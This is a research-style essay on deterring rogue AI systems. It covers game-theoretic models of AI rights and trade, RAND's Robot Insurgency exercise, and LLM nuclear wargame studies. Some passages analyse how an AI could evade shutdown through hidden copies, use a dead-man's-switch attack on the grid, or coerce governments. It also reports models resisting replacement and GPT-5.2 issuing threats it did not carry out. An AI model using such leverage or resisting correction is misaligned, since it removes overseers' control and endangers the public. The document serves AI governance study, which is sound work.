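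Parity also depends on how quickly the state could find a hostile AI system, isolate it and restore what it had damaged, and governments publish very little about this. Burnham has ordered a rapid review of cyber defences in every British government department. Its detailed findings will probably stay secret because a list of the weakest departments would help attackers, so Fearon's problem of private information applies here too.

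## Theory: can an AI system be deterred?

A government can threaten prison or reprisals against the people behind AI-assisted attacks. An AI system acting for itself has no body to imprison and no voters to answer to. The earlier condition for deterrence, pB − qC < V, still applies, but it is much less clear what would count as a loss to such a system, or what would make holding back worthwhile.

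Deterrence doesn't require a target that is conscious or can feel fear. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume only that AI systems pursue goals and respond to incentives. Words such as "value" and "belief" then describe how a system acts, not what it feels.

### What a state could take away

Unlike Schelling's unmanned vehicle, an AI system with long-term plans has something to lose. Almost any such plan takes computing power, electricity and money, and a state can seize or destroy all three.

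Some goals would leave a state with little to threaten. A system whose only goal was to release a pathogen would have achieved it before anyone could punish the system. The threat of deletion might not deter a system whose goal was to get a project completed if another system would carry on the work.

Copying also weakens punishment. Suppose a system has 20 hidden copies, and investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would find all 20 only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). If the system needs just one surviving copy, investigators probably couldn't carry out a threat to delete it. But they would find 18 copies on average, which would be a severe loss to a system that wanted as much computing power as possible.

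Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies of an AI system as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. A state could then threaten the whole group for what one copy did, much as it can fine a company for an employee's actions. If the copies had developed different goals, punishing one might not matter to the others.

### Whether the system would believe the threat

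*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and wants zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it. The system does best if it steals and escapes punishment, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and is punished. People will punish it only if that leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. The system can predict their choice, so it buys the zinc if they would punish theft and steals it otherwise.

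By this test, RAND's last resorts would make poor threats. If shutting down the internet would do a country 100 units of damage and a theft does 5, the system can expect to get away with the theft. Twenty such thefts would do as much damage as the shutdown, but no single theft would justify it unless the government treated the first as a warning of the rest. Freezing a bank account or cutting off a rented server is a much smaller punishment but a more believable threat.

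The government would also have to know which system to punish, and the system would have to recognise the threat as real. The system might mistake it for a test, since developers often test models with invented emergencies.

### Cities, civilians and territory

Threats still matter after fighting starts, because each side can hold back some weapons to give the other a reason to do the same. This restraint often depends on focal points, which are conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to respect without an agreement. People who must all choose the same positive number without talking tend to pick 1. In war, a shoreline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point. In Korea, China and the United States fought each other without trying to conquer each other's territory.

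Schelling thought it mattered whether a limit applied to both sides, because each could then answer a breach in kind. Goldstein doubts that AI systems and people could answer each other in this way. Any copy of a general-purpose system might join the fighting, so there may be no AI civilians for a government to spare in return for the safety of its own. AI systems may also have no cities or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities, where bombing them would kill many people.

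Goldstein represents the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if the other does. The first number in each cell is humanity's payoff and the second is the AI side's:

| | AI side limits the war | AI side wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity limits the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Humanity wages total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

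The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and would get only 0.3 by switching to total war. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1, and would get 0 by switching to limited war.

The trust a limited war requires depends on how much a side gets by escalating while the other holds back. If r is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 0.4r and escalating is worth 0.3r + 0.1(1 − r), so holding back is better only if r is above one half. If escalating while the other side holds back were worth 0.35 instead of 0.3, r would have to be above two thirds. Focal points matter because they can raise r without negotiation.

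Goldstein may overstate how few conspicuous limits people and AI systems would share. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they would probably recognise many of the same ones that people do. The two sides might also need some of the same things. For example, an AI system that ran on the public electricity grid would have a reason to leave power stations alone until it had its own supply.

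One of Goldstein's remedies comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that governments publish "price lists" stating what an attacker would lose for each kind of attack. In Goldstein's version, a list might match each human city to a cluster of computers that people would destroy if an AI system attacked that city. This would deter the system only if losing the cluster mattered more to it than what it would gain from the attack, and a system with copies elsewhere might accept the loss. The system might also doubt that the government would carry out the threat, because the cluster would probably belong to a company and serve millions of people, and destroying it would hurt the government's own economy.

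Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect and the systems would have something to lose. Threatening the territory would do little to deter the systems unless they moved most of their hardware there and kept few copies elsewhere. The territory could also become the protected headquarters that Karnofsky thought AI systems would need to defeat humanity. As the systems built more there, they would have more to lose but also be better able to fight.

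### Threats against a system that expects shutdown

AI companies routinely replace old models with better ones. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A system that understands this will expect its owner to shut it down or retrain it even if it behaves well. Threatening to shut it down for attacking people then gives it no additional reason not to attack. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's similar point that capital punishment leaves no room for a heavier penalty.

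Suppose shutdown is worth 0 to the system, victory over humanity is worth 1, and restraint is worth S. If an attack succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in shutdown, its expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The system attacks when p is greater than S. If S is 0, it attacks even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of victory. If S is 0.3, it attacks only if its chance of victory is above 0.3.

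S depends on what people offer and on how likely the system thinks they are to keep their word. An offer worth 0.6 gives an S of 0.3 if the system puts that chance at one in two, and 0.06 if it puts it at one in ten.

Good defences discourage an attack only if S is above zero. With S at 0.3, a government that cuts the system's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2 deters the attack. With S at 0, the same defences make the attack more likely to fail, but the system still has no reason not to try. Denial is still useful then because it stops attacks, just as a barrier across the road would stop Schelling's unmanned vehicle.

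The example assumes that nothing is worse for the system than shutdown, which may be false. A government could threaten to undo everything the system had achieved, or to train a successor to work against its goals. If failure were worth −0.5, the system would expect to gain from attacking only when p was above one third, even with S at 0. But the threat would work only if the system believed that people would not carry it out if it complied. Carrying it out could also be cruel if AI systems can suffer.

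A system might also hold back because it expects a better opportunity later. Suppose its chance of success is 0.2 today and will be 0.6 next year, and it has a 0.5 chance of still operating then. Waiting gives it a 0.3 chance of success overall, which is better than acting now, so it waits even if nobody has threatened it. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that deterrence is working.

The paperclip model and Salib and Goldstein make different assumptions about what a restrained AI system has to lose, which is why they seem to disagree about penalties. In the paperclip model, a system that buys its zinc keeps what it makes, so it has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems have no such stake under current law, and they propose to give them one.

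### The case for contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein begin with a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, an attack means shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI side, it means disempowering people permanently. The first number is again humanity's payoff:

| | AI side attacks | AI side ignores humanity |
|---|---|---|
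| **Humanity attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humanity ignores AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order is disputable. If the two sides needed each other so much that victory was worth only 2,500, neither would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and the game would become a stag hunt. An AI system that still relied on people to run its power stations might well be in that position.

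One possible reform is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people could still make the systems work for them, but a system that obeyed would get a payoff of 1,500 and humanity would get 3,500. Both would do better than under the alternatives, since the system would get 1,000 by fighting and humanity would get 3,000 by leaving the system alone. However, a small change to the payoffs would make the arrangement fail. If victory over a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share, which is too little to give the AI side more than 1,000 and humanity more than 3,000.

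This reform also has a credibility problem. Humans would lose whatever AI systems gained, so the systems would have good reason to suspect that people would withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. A narrower promise to store the files of retired systems might be easier to believe, because storage costs very little. That promise would raise S a little if a system cared about the chance of running again.

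Salib and Goldstein prefer the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. If the customer didn't provide the computing time, the system could sue. Property rights would stop the system's owner from taking what it earned.

In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade, so peace becomes more valuable after 1,667 trades. They ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is wrong if either side is too impatient. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed

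3 / (1 − δ)

This stays below 5,000 unless δ exceeds 0.9994. With one trade a day, a side that valued next year's trades at less than about 80 percent of today's would still prefer to attack. More frequent or more valuable trades would make peace easier to sustain.

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but none of the people involved expected to become vastly more capable than their trading partners, as an AI system might.

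### Credibility, multiple players and rising AI power

No court could enforce a contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other, because the winner would control any remaining courts. Salib and Goldstein accept this and rely instead on many small contracts that courts can enforce. A government could still cancel the AI systems' rights. Salib and Goldstein compare AI systems to foreign companies, which cannot vote but seldom face taxes high enough to make their property rights worthless, because such taxes would end useful trade. AI systems would have this protection only while trade with them was useful.

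When trade is worth more than an attack, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which both sides may still attack out of distrust. If long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

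The model also treats humanity as one player. In practice, a company that shuts down a misaligned system gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein see this as a reason for legislation, but one country's laws would not bind developers elsewhere. A system with secure rights in Canada might still face threats from a company or government in another country.

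A court that fined an AI system would need to know which of many systems owed the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which AI systems could own assets. Courts could confiscate a misbehaving A-corp's assets or dissolve it. A system might behave well only until it was rich enough to turn on people. The paper argues that such systems would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. It also argues that A-corps with profitable businesses would have their own reasons to stop rogue AI, which is plausible if the A-corps have different goals, but much less so if most of them run copies of the same model.

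Rising AI power is a harder problem because, as Salib and Goldstein accept, a system able to defeat humanity while losing almost nothing would have little reason to trade. They expect less powerful systems to keep trading because of comparative advantage. Even a system that is better than people at everything may gain by hiring them for less valuable work, which frees it for what it does best. But this argument fails if the system is short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy.

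Contract and property rights could also help a system become dangerous by letting it buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped a system gain power, even if no one had been harmed yet.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how trade would affect people as their leverage declined. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal. If an AI system could do people great harm, they might accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than before the system existed.

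In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI makes those resources s times as productive in human hands. People therefore need a share of 1/s to be as well off as before, or a fifth if s is 5. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without human help. Suppose AI doesn't care about people, and a fifth of the resources is also enough to support the human work it depends on. Then a division can make both sides better off than they would be without each other only if θ is below 0.8.

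When AI no longer needs people (θ = 1), trade alone cannot protect them. The AI side would have no reason to leave people a fifth of the resources unless they could destroy more than a fifth of everything it could produce. As AI grows more productive, a bombing or blackout of a given size destroys a smaller fraction of its output, so a threat that deters it today may be too small to deter it later.

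Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing. Mohseni notes the writer Matthew Barnett's counterargument that an AI system with no need for people would have less reason to harm them. Still, a system indifferent to people would be dangerous if it wanted the land and energy they need.

### Deals and commitments that software might make

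Some deals wouldn't need new legislation. A developer could pay a system for its work, or for a promise not to sabotage research into controlling AI. In the earlier example, a system with a 0.1 chance of a successful attack would hold back in return for anything it valued at more than 0.1, or more than 0.2 if it thought it had a 50% chance of being paid. The developer can offer the least while the system is weak, but that is also when the system has most reason to doubt the developer, who could take its help and then retrain it.

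Software might be able to make promises that people cannot. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers AI agents designed to be unable to cheat. Anyone who can identify such an agent can trust it to cooperate without knowing anything about its user's motives.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* examines more flexible commitments. A system might adopt the rule "if I can prove that you would give me everything, I will demand everything; otherwise I will accept no less than half, and fight if we disagree." Two systems with this rule could settle on equal shares. But if one of them had already committed to demanding 70 percent, the demands would add up to more than the whole and the systems would fight. A system may therefore want to commit first, or refuse to find out what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by going first. DiGiovanni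 does not assume the two would reach an equilibrium.

These commitments work only if the other side can check them. DiGiovanni suggests tools for examining how a system works internally, rules that outsiders can audit, and servers that both sides trust. His model makes the large assumption that the commitments are fully credible. Checking would also be one-sided in a deal between an AI system and a government, because nobody can inspect a prime minister's mind or bind the next prime minister. AI systems might find it easier to trust one another than to trust people, which could help them combine against a state.

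### How AI systems might deter states

An AI system might threaten targets such as cities, hospitals and power grids to stop a government from shutting it down. Hidden copies could give it something like a second-strike capability, because they could retaliate after the government had destroyed the main data centre.

Suppose a government expects an AI system to do 50 units of damage if it stays on. Shutting it down would prevent this but carries a 30 percent chance of triggering a hidden attack that would do 200 units of damage. That is an expected loss of 60, so the government leaves the system running. But if the government thinks the attack is just as likely whether or not it shuts the system down, the threat gives it no reason to hold back. An AI system, like a state, can therefore deter a government only if the government believes the system will refrain from attacking when left alone.

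If the system demonstrated a cyberattack to make its threat believable, it could lose its weapon, as with the undiscovered software flaw described earlier. It might make the threat more convincing by planting software that would automatically attack the grid unless it received a regular signal to wait, but a maintenance fault could then cause a blackout that nobody intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns more generally that the ability to make credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship as well as cooperation.

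People could build a similar device. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that a "dead hand" could destroy resources valuable to AI if it ever took over. They take the idea from a Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. In the example based on Mohseni's model, the device would have to destroy more than a fifth of the AI side's potential output to protect people's standard of living. It would also have to survive attempts to disable it, and people would need many of the resources it destroyed.

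An AI system might have leverage over a state without threatening anyone. If a country's hospitals and banks could not work without the system, shutting it down would harm the country even if the system did not retaliate. Governments can limit this leverage by keeping older systems in working order and practising how to manage without AI.

### Shaping goals instead of making threats

Some researchers think focusing on bargaining with AI systems is a mistake, because developers can shape the systems' goals. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects AI systems to remain subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, argues that a machine designed to serve human preferences, but uncertain what they are, would let people overrule it. A government wouldn't need to deter a system like that.

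But training may produce goals that nobody intended. A system that already has such goals may treat retraining as an attack, as in Salib and Goldstein's game. The power to correct a system's goals therefore makes threats less necessary if training works, but lowers S if training has already produced unintended goals.

Partial success might not be enough either. Mohseni finds that if there is no limit to the resources an AI system seeks, its goals must get ever closer to a perfect match with people's as it becomes more capable. Competition could also undo good training. If systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, aligned systems will survive only if people reliably penalise the others, for example by retiring them or refusing to buy from them. These penalties could work even on systems that ignored threats, because they would affect which systems stayed in use.

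Training might also make a system easier to deter by giving it modest aims. If the system valued half of the available resources 90% as much as all of them, a believable offer of half would deter it unless its chance of victory was above 90%. The same offer would do much less to deter the risk-loving system described earlier. But a developer who could reliably give a system modest aims could probably also give it aims that made deterrence unnecessary.

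## Exercises and simulations: how officials and language models handle threats

Before a government can threaten an AI system, its officials have to work out that they are facing one. In 2025, RAND ran an exercise on this problem in which officials and analysts responded to a large cyberattack of unknown origin. Other researchers have put language models in charge of fictional countries and recorded how the models made and answered nuclear threats.

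### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and each group had two hours to discuss two stages of the crisis and recommend a response.

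Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior decision-makers in the American government, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied between groups. The fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts.

In the first stage, the players learned that someone had attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. They considered taking military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems to contain the damage.

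The second stage took place a week later. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer-controlled machinery around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motives and did not communicate.

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure. But they doubted that the government could do this selectively. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and ran those systems. Once they knew about the AI agents, all four groups wanted to counterattack, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using the electromagnetic pulse weapons that Vermeer examined.

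Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

### Why retaliation depended on attribution

The players' preferred response depended on who they thought had attacked:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
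|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking the Chinese government to help it clear infected networks.

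Here is an example with invented costs. Suppose the attacker is either China or a rogue AI. Mobilising against China costs the United States 20 units if China is guilty and 100 if it is not, because the AI spreads while the two countries confront each other. Cooperating costs 80 if China is guilty and 20 if it is not. If p is the chance that China did it, the expected costs are:

mobilise: 20p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 80p

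cooperate: 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

Mobilising is better only if p is above about 0.57. False evidence that raised p from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore reverse the decision, and a rogue AI trying to make its opponents fight each other would have a reason to plant such evidence.

Waiting for better evidence is more valuable when the government is less certain. With p at 0.57, the expected damage is about 54 units whichever choice the government makes, compared with 20 if it knew the truth, so it should be willing to accept up to 34 units of extra damage while it investigates. With p at 0.9, the expected damage from mobilising is 28 units, so it should accept no more than 8 extra. A fairly confident government may therefore act before its investigators have finished, even though it has a one in ten chance of confronting the wrong opponent.

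The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would also push them towards more aggressive action. This makes mistakes more likely, because officials will probably fear another attack most in the first few days, when they know least about who carried out the first.

A week is a plausible time for attribution but may be optimistic, since OpenAI took about that long to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

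Identifying an AI agent as the attacker might not be enough, because the players also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the United States might need China's help while also holding it responsible.

The players listed some measures that made sense whoever was to blame: stronger cyberdefences for infrastructure and military communications, isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Most of these are forms of denial, which doesn't require identifying the attacker. All four groups also wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, against the AI agents. They recommended setting up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

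The players considered deterrence mainly as a way to stop other states from exploiting the crisis. The capabilities they asked for included options for deterring states and for attacking the AI agents, but none for deterring the agents. They wanted to understand the agents' motives so that they could communicate with them. But the agents in the scenario were silent and their aims were unknown, so the players had nothing obvious to threaten. The exercise therefore shows how hard it might be for a government to start using deterrence against a rogue AI, but it doesn't test whether a threat would work.

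Other findings also depend heavily on the scenario. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, partly because in RAND's scenario the agents had already spread around the world. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs and report what players discussed, not how many supported each option. They planned to run it again with players who could attribute the attack quickly or who had better-protected infrastructure. That would be a stronger test because it would show whether faster attribution leads to better decisions.

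### Language models in nuclear crises

Simulations with language models are much cheaper to repeat than exercises with officials. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. In each simulation, language models controlled all eight invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the simulations covered 14 simulated days, gave the countries 27 possible actions, and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

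All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over a simulation. Average escalation was higher at the end than at the start, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. Nuclear attacks were rare.

Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

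On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. If a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make it more extreme.

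| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 games | 9 of 14 | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 games | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 games | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. That is a much milder step, because a leader can signal without firing anything.)

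Full nuclear war was rare, with only three cases. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, points out that the accident rule caused two of them. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, though both choices were already near the top of the escalation ladder. In the third case, Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

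No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices.

### Did the threats work?

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred the models. He counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent stepped down on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent). Opponents stepped down even less often after tactical nuclear strikes, in 18 percent of cases according to the paper's main text or 14 percent (4 of 28) according to its appendix.

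Payne's 27 percent is closer to a measure of what strategists call compellence, which means making an opponent stop or undo something it is already doing. He groups opponents that stayed put with those that escalated, but a threat to retaliate against a further advance succeeds if the opponent stays put. The figures therefore don't quite show that deterrence failed. Schelling and others thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence.

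A fair test would also compare this with how often opponents stepped down on turns when nobody had threatened them. Threats that worked 27 percent of the time would be fairly useful if that rate were 10 percent, but if it were 40 percent, the threats might have made matters worse. The count of 28 tactical strikes also excludes any on a game's last turn, including at least one that won the game.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats but had a poor record of carrying them out. Claude made only 34. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only conventional operations. Gemini predicted another conventional move, citing this sort of gap between words and actions. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Under deterrence theory, such threats should fail, because a target that has seen several bluffs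 has good reason to expect another.

Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, each with a strong reputation for doing what it said, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended their game on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 with equally good reputations played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games in different scenarios, one about a shift in power and the other about keeping allies. They show that credibility doesn't guarantee restraint, but they are far too few to show that it causes escalation.

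### How much of the escalation comes from the game

Payne's rules reward escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gains territory, and a side wins outright once it is far enough ahead. Until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, threatening to destroy cities gains no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat, so a leader who wants the larger threat to count has a reason to use a nuclear weapon first. Real leaders might gain nothing from doing so, and their country might not survive the retaliation.

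The instructions also discourage concessions. In one scenario, the model is told that its opponent is about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, its allies will desert it if it looks weak. These instructions make it less surprising that the models never made concessions.

Payne answers that the prompts cannot explain everything, because the three models played very differently when given the same prompts, and each played both countries. That is a good reason to think the models have different tendencies, but it doesn't show how much of their shared behaviour, such as refusing to concede, came from the prompts and the scoring.

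Deadlines seemed to greatly affect how GPT-5.2 played. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Payne suggests that training had given it a strong preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But the scenarios with deadlines also included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of these other dangers.

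A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that goals may matter more to escalation than the models' own tendencies. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players could set their own aims and describe any move they liked. They tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without any tests. Nuclear use began only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

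League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they do not claim to have found the cause. Their set-up differed from Payne's in two important ways: players began without assigned goals, and they could invent moves instead of choosing from a menu. They propose testing each difference separately, with hundreds of runs of one model in one scenario.

Training data may also contribute. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that the texts used to train language models contain a great deal about coercion and nuclear strategy and relatively little about de-escalation. A model may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier.

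### Newer models and human players

Models chose nuclear options less often in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. In those crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 percent of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, but it also recommended no escalation at all more often than any other model.

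These results are closer to Payne's than they look, because he reports the share of games with nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues report the share of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. A player with an independent 1.9 percent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision would choose it at least once in about 45 percent of games that long (1 − 0.981³¹), still well below Payne's 95 percent. The rules, the stakes and an opponent that responded probably explain some of the remaining gap.

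The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and the five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models chose these options more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

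Earlier work had found similar instability. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that a model could make different decisions when researchers reworded a prompt or ran the same one again. Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

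None of this shows that models are more warlike than people, because that would require people to play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions and strategy. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. But the game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have fired fewer nuclear weapons than the models did under Payne's rules.

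People may behave unrealistically in these games too. League and Dawson note that war games strongly bias human players towards action. An expert playing Payne's game might work out that escalation wins territory and destroys no real cities. Models can also treat a scenario as fiction, especially if its countries are called Alpha and Beta, and their written reasoning may not show whether they have.

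### Advising a leader and facing a threat

These simulations are most relevant to how a model might advise people. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use models to support human decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A model could still influence which options those people consider.

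That influence could be especially dangerous in a crisis like the first stage of RAND's exercise, when officials don't know who has attacked and badly want advice. They have good reason to be careful, because in the simulations a model's recommendation could change with the wording of the question, the deadline, the country it was advising and chance. An official who asked the same model again might get a different answer.

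The simulations provide very little evidence about whether a government could deter an AI system acting for itself. In Payne's games, the threats were against a fictional country's army, territory and cities. A model that ignored them might lose the game, but it did not lose computing power, money or the chance to keep running. Its choices are some evidence of how it plays a leader who cares about territory and reputation, but little evidence of what it would protect if it had long-term goals of its own. A model acting for itself might be easier or harder to deter than the leader it plays.

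In some experiments, a model learns that its operators plan to replace it. These come closer to testing deterrence, but they mostly test whether the model will resist, not whether the threat of replacement would change its behavior beforehand.

In a more direct experiment, researchers could give a model a long task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and tell it that it would lose the rest of its computing budget if caught cheating. They could then vary the chance of detection and the size of the loss, which are q and C in the condition for deterrence. If the penalty deterred the model, it should cheat less as either one increased. The researchers would also need to test the model with an instruction not to cheat but no penalty, because it might obey the rule and ignore the penalty. The model would also have to believe that it could lose the budget, which may be hard to achieve if it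 recognises the experiment as a test.

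## Technical analysis: could an AI lead defeat nuclear retaliation?

In Payne's games, a leader who used nuclear weapons had to expect the other side to have some left. A real state with a large lead in AI might try to prevent retaliation by finding its rival's weapons before launch, cutting off the leaders who would order their use, or shooting down any that were still fired. A state that could do this reliably would arguably have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule every rival.

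### Why arsenals are the hardest test

A country with AGI might beat any army in the world. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine it setting the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to work on its adversaries' cyber defences. But it still couldn't dictate terms to a government able to destroy its cities in return, so they think whether AGI defeats nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first.

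The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that an AI lead would defeat nuclear retaliation. He thinks superintelligent AI would find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib, who cite him, are unsure. Nuclear weapons rely on simple mid-20th-century technology and aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

Wealth alone has not overcome even a small nuclear arsenal. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic power of North Korea, but they have had little success making its government do things it strongly opposes. An AI system trying to overrule governments would face nuclear weapons held by nine states.

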